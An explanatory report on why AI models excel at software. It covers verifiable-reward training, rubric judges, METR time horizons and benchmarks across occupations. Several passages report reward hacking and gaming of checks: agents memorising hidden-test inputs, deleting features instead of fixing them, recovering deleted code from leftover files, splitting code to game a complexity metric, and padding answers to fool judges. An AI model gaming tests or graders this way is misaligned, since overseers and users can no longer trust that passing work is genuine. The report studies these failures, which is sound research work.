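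Reflection, for example, designed Beam for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. In the first midtraining stage, coding made up 45% of the tokens, science and mathematics 30%, and general knowledge 15%. Reinforcement learning then ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and produced more than 100 million attempts. Three of its eight subject areas were software engineering, competitive programming and command-line use. This gave Beam a lot of practice at software work, although the reinforcement learning also covered web search and professional office tasks.

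The effects of effort and data are hard to separate because companies spend much of their effort collecting and making data. Chess is a useful comparison because few companies sell it and a program can easily tell who won. In a published talk, OpenAI co-founder Karpathy recalls that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He believes the main cause was a large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI had decided to add to pretraining, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

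GPT-4 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the anecdote isn't a controlled experiment. If Karpathy is right, a sudden improvement in one field may come from a decision about training data that users never hear about. It would also mean that models don't become good at a field just because answers in it are easy to check, since chess was just as easy to check before OpenAI added the chess data.

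Karpathy's own explanation changed along these lines. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, an earlier blog post, attributed the uneven progress of language models to how easily a machine can check the work. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy called it some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and said that companies build more training environments for work with high economic value, such as code. The summary published with the talk turns this into a rough formula:

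capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Karpathy posted that summary with a note saying an AI model wrote it, and the formula does not appear in the transcript. The formula is best read as a list of causes. The factors have no units, and economic value probably acts mostly by attracting attention and data, so multiplying all four would count the same influence more than once. Multiplication is still a good way to express the idea that a field scoring close to zero on any factor should show no spike, however high it scores on the others.

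Karpathy also gives an example from within programming. He wrote a very short program that trains a small language model and kept asking AI models to simplify it further. They could not, and he complains that their own code is often bloated and full of copied passages. He guesses that companies do not yet reward simplicity in training, and he sees no fundamental reason why models could not learn it. If he is right, the models are skilled at roughly the parts of coding they were trained on, which is hard to explain by their architecture.

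### What a limited training budget implies

Training a model harder on code might leave it worse at other things. Shu and Wei (2026) try to prove in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* that something like this follows from the mathematics of training. Their paper contains theorems and a small worked example but no experiments.

They picture each training step as a short move through the space of possible weights. The total distance moved is the training budget, and every step divides its length among the model's skills. The share that goes to skill i is

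E_i = |∇C_i · g| / Σ_j |∇C_j · g|

where C_i is the model's score on the skill, ∇C_i is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that score fastest, and g is the gradient that training follows. A skill gets a large share when the step happens to point in a direction that matters to it. If the training data are mostly code, most steps will suit code, and a skill that hardly affects the training score, such as planning over several weeks, will get little.

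The shares add up to one, so a larger share for code leaves less for everything else. Suppose the budget is 100 units and each unit spent on a skill raises its score by at least half a point. If code gets 40 units, the other skills together gain at least 30 points. If code gets 60, that minimum falls to 20. The other skills could gain more than this, because the theorem only guarantees a minimum.

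This result depends on the assumptions that scores change smoothly as the weights change, that training makes no skill worse, and that the improvement from each unit of budget stays between two fixed limits. Some of the scarcity comes from the definition, which splits a step that helps with both code and law into two shares even if each skill gains as much as it would have alone.

Shu and Wei also state that uneven spending must lead to uneven gains, apart from small errors, but their assumptions don't guarantee this. For example, training could first spend two units of budget on code, each raising the code score by half a point, and later spend one unit on law, raising the law score by a full point. Code would receive twice the budget, but both scores would rise by one point. Their conclusion would follow if a unit of budget produced the same improvement throughout training, which the paper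 does not assume.

The theory does allow effort spent on one skill to benefit another when the directions that improve them are similar, which the paper calls positive coupling. In practice, the models in *daVinci-Dev* also improved on scientific tests after training on pull requests and agent runs. But Reflection found that training Beam to handle longer texts often made it worse at other things. Reflection tried a range of mixtures and settled on one in which 35% of the tokens repeated earlier material.

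NVIDIA's team similarly filled a fifth of its midtraining mixture with pretraining data, to keep the model from losing general abilities while it was trained on software engineering. A company can also buy more computing time, so that extra training on code need not reduce training on law. How much training on code weakens other skills therefore depends on how closely the skills are related and how much the company is willing to spend. Both have to be measured, because the theory doesn't specify them.

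## Tasks that a machine can check

Training a model more intensively on code requires scoring millions of attempts. This is practical because a computer can run the code and test whether it works. If such checks are the reason AI is ahead in software, AI should be strong wherever they exist and weaker in the parts of software work that lack them.

### What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

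- People agree on what counts as a good result.
- Each check is quick.
- Each check is cheap.
- The verdict is seldom wrong (researchers call wrong verdicts noise).
- A computer can check many attempts at once.

This is close to a list by the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei doesn't list cost separately, but a test that takes only ten minutes can still be expensive if it uses a thousand chips. Wei also asks for a graded score, so that a training program can rank good attempts. Karpathy's version, which Willison quotes, adds that the model must be able to start a new attempt.

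Automated marking can be unreliable even when the correct answer is a number. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used a language model to mark answers to science questions. When the correct answer was 3.5 m/s, the model sometimes accepted 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s and sometimes rejected them. Reflection had to rewrite such questions to specify the units and the precision.

### Easy to check and easy to do

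Some tasks are much harder to do than to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Wei also gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

Wei's software example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But a layperson can only check the parts they can see. Someone who uploads a photo and sees it appear will not notice that the site stores passwords unprotected.

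Reading a program to find out whether it is correct is slow, but running a good set of tests is fast because somebody has already done the slow work of writing them. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, asks whether two people would come up with the same tests for the same system. They probably wouldn't, so even a fully automatic check depends on a person's judgment about what matters enough to test.

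Programmers were writing automatic tests for their own use long before anyone trained a language model on them. Lawyers and event planners have no comparable collection of automatic checks.

### One training update, step by step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns these checks into changes in a model's weights:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as a bug report and a copy of the project's files.
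2. The model makes several separate attempts, which differ because it chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. A checker runs the tests on each result and gives it a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and the tokens in the worse attempts less probable.
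6. The updated model moves on to other tasks.

A common method for the comparison is group relative policy optimization. It gives each attempt i an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is the attempt's own reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small model this way on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts at each.

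Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a bug fix and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are then:

- each passing attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each failing attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Each passing attempt therefore counts three times as much as each failing one. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, a group like this contributes nothing to the update.

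The method usually limits how much the model can change in response to one group of attempts. With a limit of 20%, for example, a passing attempt stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more probable than when the model made it.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, including its mistakes. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code-editor company Cursor, notes that one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the final reward hardly reflects the error. Cursor addressed this by inserting a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and training the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

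The practice has to happen on a very large scale. Reflection ran 100 million attempts in four weeks of training Beam, with tens of thousands running at a time. Half of the attempts finished within about 12 minutes. If that was also the average, running them one after another would have taken about 2,300 years. Beam could reliably solve roughly 10% of the competitive programming problems in its training set at the start and roughly 70% by the end. Some of that gain may be specific to those problems. Beam's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark that Reflection kept out of the training, rose from 35% to 41% in the last fifth of the run.

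### How much verifier's law says

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei also writes that AI will solve all tasks that are "possible to solve and easy to verify". Part of this is true almost by definition, since reinforcement learning only works on tasks that can be scored.

The law is a stronger claim if "proportional" is meant literally, because every improvement in checking should then make training easier. Wei's reason for the law is that good checks allow many training steps with a lot of information in each. As evidence, Wei notes that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei adds that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which leaves few of them for comparison.

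Experiments with faulty checkers suggest that training can tolerate some checking errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. Error rates of up to 20% lowered its performance by no more than about one percentage point on average, though the results are uncertain enough that the true loss could be larger.

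Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain why training can survive so many errors. If the errors are random, they shrink the average training signal by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts that pass) − (share of correct attempts that fail)

With both shares at 10%, J is 0.8, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. When J is 0, the verdicts contain no information, and when J is negative, training makes the model worse. A checker can therefore be useful even if it is far from perfect, although random errors can lower the model's final performance when the training budget is fixed.

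A model can improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model's pretraining data included many of the test problems.

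The claim that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check depends on what "possible" means. A computer can instantly check a guess at a random 20-character password, but a model that only guesses will fail every time, so reinforcement learning gets no signal to learn from. The claim is plausible if "possible" means that the model already succeeds sometimes, but it doesn't explain those first successes. They usually come from pretraining or worked examples, so a full explanation has to include training data as well as verifiability.

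The law works best as a rule of thumb for tasks that a model can already do some of the time. Among those tasks, we should expect faster progress where checks are quick and cheap.

### Making tasks out of repositories

Reinforcement learning uses up tasks quickly, because a task stops being useful once the model always solves it. Ordinary code repositories can supply more. In one method, the model's developer restores a project to its state before a change that programmers made, then asks the model to make that change. Tests of the new behaviour must fail before the change and pass after it ("fail-to-pass"), and tests of everything else must pass both times ("pass-to-pass").

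Another way to create a task is to remove a working feature from a software project. In Reflection's procedure, an AI agent reads the project, picks a feature, such as weekly repeating events in a calendar program, and deletes its code and tests. The rest of the project must still pass its own tests. The agent also writes a description of the missing feature, which becomes the task. Hidden tests then check whether the model has rebuilt the feature. These tests must fail on the stripped project and pass when the original code is restored, which also proves that the task has a solution.

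Cursor uses a similar method, with the project's existing tests as the reward. Reflection's hidden tests allow for different designs, since a model might build repeating events in a way the original programmers never considered.

Deleting a feature completely is difficult. Cursor's model once found a leftover cache file from a Python tool, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode (the compiled form of Java programs) to reconstruct a missing component. Reflection used hostile agents to search for such leftovers before training, and graded each submission in a separate environment so that the model could not tamper with the tests.

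Reflection began with several million checkable tasks from all its subject areas and kept nearly one million. It discarded tasks with misleading instructions, tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and tasks on which most attempts failed or most passed. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous version.

Automatic checking gives software an advantage beyond having code in the training data. A company could delete clauses from contracts and have a model replace them, as it can with code, but it would have no quick way to test the replacements. However, the checks for code take a great deal of engineering, so some of software's seemingly natural advantage comes from company effort.

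### From a single function to a research programme

Software and AI research include work at both ends of the scale. The table gives rough estimates for four examples.

| Work | Criterion | Time for one check | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function with unit tests | The tests pass | Seconds | Missing tests |
| A faster GPU kernel | Same results in less time | Seconds to minutes | Small variations in timing and rounding |
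| A training run that takes weeks | Quality of the finished model | Weeks | Chance and imperfect benchmarks |
| A research direction | Later usefulness, on which experts may disagree | Months to years | Many other causes of success or failure |

Writing a GPU kernel is in some ways an even better training task than writing a function, because the kernel's speed gives a graded score, whereas unit tests usually give only a pass or a fail.

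The long training run has a fairly objective result but is too slow and expensive. Eight attempts at a run like Olmo 3's would need eight clusters of 1,024 chips each for about 56 days and would yield eight rewards. Developers can get a faster result from a smaller experiment, but it will be noisier. Reflection found that very small models are a poor guide to large ones.

ML engineering includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. A model can get a great deal of checked practice at writing kernels, repairing data-processing code and finding out why a program crashes, but very little at deciding which of two training recipes will give the better model two months later. If verifiability is the main cause of AI's strength, an AI system should be much better at the first three tasks than at choosing a recipe, even though all four belong to the same engineer's job.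 The substrate argument gives no reason to expect this difference.

Choosing a research direction is harder still to practise. Even after the research ends, people can disagree about whether it was worth doing, and nobody can rerun the same two years with a different choice.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can miss serious mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

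Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others passed incomplete solutions. If a model passes 80.3% of the tasks and 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks are both passed and broken, and those passes are hard to interpret.

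In training, a wrong pass changes what the model learns. Suppose a weak test had passed one of the six bad bug fixes in the worked example. Three attempts would then have had a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.29 each. The bad fix's advantage would have been −0.58 without the error, so the model would have become more likely to repeat the fix instead of less likely.

An error in the checker does more harm if the model can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. But when another group trained a model on short Python problems with incomplete tests, the tests inflated its training reward by about eight points, and its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

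Agents on long coding projects do find such gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests checked whether several features worked together, as the written instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

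The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The gap was larger for larger projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. In one case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing the intended job. That is probably too broad, since an honest programmer can also write parts that work separately but fail together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the failures came from lack of skill. Either way, passing the visible tests is weaker evidence that a program works when the program is large.

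An agent can also follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. In an experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix problems in proposed software changes. Anthropic's Fable removed the feature that contained the problem in 44 of 125 runs. When a checker reported removed features, that number fell to zero. Other models also removed features much less often with the checker, so a more complete check can solve this kind of problem once someone has noticed it.

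Developers keep having to notice new ways that models game these checks. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* mentions a model that learned to split code into artificially small functions because this improved a measure of complexity. When Reflection trained Beam, it had a language model inspect patches that passed their tests, and any patch judged to be cheating received a correctness reward of zero. The team had to update the judge's instructions during the run as Beam found new ways to cheat.

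### Patches that pass and patches that people accept

A patch can pass the tests and still be unwelcome in a real project. The code may be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something the tests don't cover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

METR recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

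Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers rejected some patches for their style, and others because they broke other code or failed to solve the original problem.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's models may do better. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, so models can get better in ways that the benchmark's tests do not measure.

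METR also found signs that the maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the test scores, but this trend was weak and became statistically insignificant when only the leading model of each period was counted. The evidence that approval was lower than the test scores is much stronger. This gap suggests that benchmarks based on tests exaggerate how good AI was at software engineering as a whole, even if they don't exaggerate how good it was at writing code that passes tests.

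### Graders for open-ended work

For work that has no tests, a developer can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether each attempt meets them. Reinforcement learning can then use these judgments much as it uses test results. If rubrics work as well as tests, software's advantage from automatic checking should shrink.

In a simple rubric, the reward is the points for the criteria that the attempt meets, divided by the total points. For example, a rubric for a question about a medicine might give 5 points for the right dose, 3 for the main side effect and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that leaves out only the side effect would get 7/10, or 0.7.

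Reflection used rubrics to train Beam on reports, spreadsheets and presentations from fields such as finance and health care. A judge could open the files and check the calculations, and an attempt received a reward of 1 if its total score was high enough. To find bad rubrics, Reflection had one judge apply the criteria while another decided whether the document achieved its purpose. Disagreement between them suggested that the task needed repair.

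The evidence for rubrics is encouraging when the judge is good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and compared each judge's verdicts with those of three leading models. With the strong judge, its scores and the leading models' scores rose together. The model trained on medical questions also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. Viswanathan and colleagues argued in 2025 that checklists were better for training than reward models, which give one overall score.

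With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after real improvement stopped. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The answer often met only half of a criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. He et al. (2025) had also reported that models learned to add long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

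*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many attempts removes noise from a judge's scores but not bias. If a judge favours long answers, training can raise the score by making answers longer without making them better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having a stronger judge mark the same answers every 20 training steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may mean only that one marks more leniently, while a growing gap suggests that the model has learned to exploit the biases of the judge it is trained on.

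A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves out something important, as Mahmoud and colleagues found even with their strong judge. When leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and very little penalised false or useless additions.

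That experiment used a small model and one training run per condition. Developers can also write rubrics that penalise errors, but it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Code has a similar problem with untested behaviour, but it is obvious when a program doesn't run, while a report full of mistakes may look good.

Rubrics are likely to help most when an expert can judge quality by reading the work, as with a contract summary or the readability of a patch. They help less when quality depends on what happens later. A judge can decide whether a research proposal has a clear hypothesis and a feasible experiment, but it has no more information about the result than the model that wrote the proposal. Training on those verdicts would teach the model to write proposals that look promising, and someone would still have to run the experiments to find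 out which proposals were actually promising.

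## How AI ability compares across fields

The explanations for AI's strength in software have different implications for other fields. Automatic checking should help just as much in mathematics, and easy access to text should help in law and office work, but the substrate argument implies that AI should be stronger in software than in other fields. Comparing these fields requires a common measure, and the best known is how long tasks take humans.

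### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. They defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Agents usually finish much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

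METR, where the research took place, finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks, the average slope is about 0.6.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 100 minutes and tries a task that takes a person 400 minutes. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2) = 1 / 4.32, or about 23%. On the same curve, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes (its 80% horizon) and 99% of the time on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate.

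The formula describes the data without explaining why longer tasks are harder. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a fixed chance of going wrong for each minute the task would take a human. The horizon would then be a half-life, and an agent with a 100-minute horizon would complete a 400-minute task one time in 16. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the failure rate within each task stayed constant.

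METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some evidence that tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, even within software. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

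### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

All of the original tasks came from software and research, so they couldn't show whether software was special. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks. These are the main results, for the best models of the time:

| Field | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
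| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

METR's software and research tasks gave a horizon of about 100 minutes, in the middle of the group that included mathematics and science, so software was not an outlier. This counts against the substrate argument, which gives no reason for a program to be as good at chemistry questions as at code. The result better fits the explanations based on text and automatic checking, since the mathematics and science tests consist of written questions with answers that a computer can mark. But these tests don't show that AI was equally good at doing science, which also involves choosing questions and running experiments.

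The human times behind these results vary in quality. METR timed people on most of its own 170 tasks and estimated the times for about 24. For SWE-bench Verified, it used engineers' guesses of how long each repair would take someone who knew the code. For the mathematics competition, it assumed that the longest of 15 questions took five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted for the chance that a good contestant would get each one right. For another set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself.

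The OSWorld benchmark, which tests computer use through the screen, includes the lengths of human demonstrations. People succeeded at only 72.36% of its tasks, so METR divided the demonstration times by that success rate. A two-minute demonstration counted as about 2.8 minutes.

For the many benchmarks that publish only a total score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of the full calculation. That is accurate enough to detect a 40- to 100-fold gap, but not to tell whether mathematics or software was slightly ahead.

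A horizon makes no sense for some tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it, so the film's length is a poor measure of the question's difficulty.

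In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reported a rough estimate by Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s already had a time horizon of hours or days in chess. This did not mean that they could do a day's work in an office.

### Computer use and robots since then

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, a main contributor to the time-horizon paper cautioned on METR's website that the true figure might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks long enough to test the best models.

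The author also stressed that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A horizon of several hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter job, because some work needs a success rate above 98%, and METR's tasks suit newcomers, with clear instructions and no need to know a company's code or customers.

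AI systems have become much better at using computers since the 2025 comparison. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer workflows, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old company website. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through emails and bank records, and respond to a message that changes the task halfway through. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows, more than any other model in the June 2026 tests.

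Under METR's formula, a score of 20.6% would correspond to a horizon of about 20 minutes if every workflow took 1.6 hours and the slope were 0.6. METR had put the software horizon of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, about 36 times as long. The gap between software and computer use may therefore have stayed large while both improved. This estimate is rough because the time humans needed only partly predicted how difficult the agents found the workflows in OSWorld 2.0.

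The reasons for failure have changed more clearly. METR's 2025 study cites an earlier finding that 75% of failures on the original OSWorld came from inaccurate mouse clicks. In OSWorld 2.0, the agents could handle the screen well enough but forgot the user's conditions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked. They also spent less than 7% of their effort finding and correcting their mistakes. Better vision alone would not fix these problems, which could also affect a long software project.

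*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that the horizons measured in software apply to tasks with checkable specifications, not to long independent work in general. It notes that fields differ in what an agent perceives, what it has to produce and how the result can be verified. The paper also describes agents that make 3D scenes by writing programs for modelling software and game engines. Coding skill can therefore help with visual work when a program can produce the picture, but robots also have to handle physical objects.

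### Paid work in many occupations

Most benchmarks consist of problems written for a test. To learn whether AI can do the work people are paid to do, researchers have given it tasks from many occupations and asked professionals to judge the results.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The people who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task, such as preparing a quote for a customer who wants medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation, takes an expert about seven hours. As Epoch AI explains, another expert compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

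Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* compared GDPval with two other tests in February 2026. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro beat or tied with the professional in 74% of comparisons. The best score on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, was 30%. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the best was 4%.

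Task length doesn't explain this order, since APEX-Agents tasks take about two hours, much less than GDPval tasks. But in APEX-Agents the agent has to find the right documents among unrelated files, and the test's makers chose tasks because models found them hard. GDPval supplies the necessary information with the task or expects the agent to find it on the web. The comparison suggests that in early 2026 AI was already good at producing professional documents, but less good at working out which information mattered when it was mixed in with unrelated files.

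AI did well on sales quotes and investigators' reports, which a computer can't easily mark. This is a problem for any explanation that relies only on automatic checking. Training on written examples and graders' judgments may have been enough for this work, or the models may have carried over skills from other fields.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is much harder. Its 240 projects come from the freelance site Upwork, and they took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost clients an average of $633. They include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and music, as well as data analysis and web applications. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

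The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in the autumn Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.25%. The success rate rose more than eightfold in a year, but AI still fell short on almost four out of five projects.

Scale Labs also publishes scores for other kinds of work. The table shows the best ones in October 2026.

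| Work | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks in open-source software | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 99.4 |
| Writing tests for software | SWE Atlas | 67.0 |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | SWE Atlas | 59.1 |
| Computer work in early drug discovery | DrugDiscoveryBench | 68.7 |
| Law | Professional Reasoning Benchmark | 61.6 |
| Finance | Professional Reasoning Benchmark | 59.5 |
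| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 21.3 |

AI scores vary widely across software tasks, so one coding benchmark can't represent software as a whole. The score in the table's first row is far higher than those for other fields, but the scores for writing tests and reorganising code are close to those for law and finance. Similar scores don't show that a model is equally good at law and at reorganising code, because each benchmark has its own standard for success.

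The freelance score is also a poor measure of how well AI does at "everything except software". Brand and Burnham point out that the index leans towards visual and audio work, partly because its makers chose projects that judges could assess by looking or listening. Early agents also lacked common professional programs such as Photoshop, which did not run on the test's Linux machines. Later tests gave agents more programs and up to 24 hours per project, so some of the progress came from these changes.

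How long one of these projects takes a person doesn't predict whether an AI agent will succeed at it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents did as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon can therefore summarise a model's software skills but not its general ability to do remote work.

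The center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent to match human judgments of older models, then used it on two new ones. People accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, but the automatic judge accepted 17.9%. To assess a project properly, the judge has to open files in professional software and inspect them, and this kind of work is difficult for AI agents. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom with an attractive picture made by an image generator, so a judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the model's flaws.

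In such fields, AI systems are weak at both doing the work and checking it, and training on this automatic judge's verdicts would often reward bad work. But the judge ranked most of the models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

### A general factor and an uneven profile

Studies commonly find that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, which may seem to contradict the large differences between fields. Epoch AI measured this tendency with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, coding or reasoning, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

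The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that most of what makes one model better than another at code also makes it better at other things. This shared tendency is the general factor. If programming depended on a separate talent, coding scores should be poor predictors of scores in other subjects.

A correlation between two tests depends on how models compare with one another, not on how high their scores are. Suppose three models can fix 50%, 75% and 99% of a set of software faults, and can make 1%, 4% and 15% of a set of advertisements. Both tests put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is exactly 1, even though all three models are far better at fixing software than at making advertisements. The shared strengths and weaknesses in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* are consistent with this pattern.

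The correlations are also stronger because the models were released at different times. In a school, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Likewise, newer models have usually been trained with more computing power and better data than older ones, and they score higher on almost everything. Epoch AI warns that its correlations partly reflect the wide range of release dates and the small number of models with scores on both tests in a pair.

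Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns beyond this general improvement. It used principal component analysis, which combines many scores into a few weighted sums that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models with high values on it were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics for their general level.

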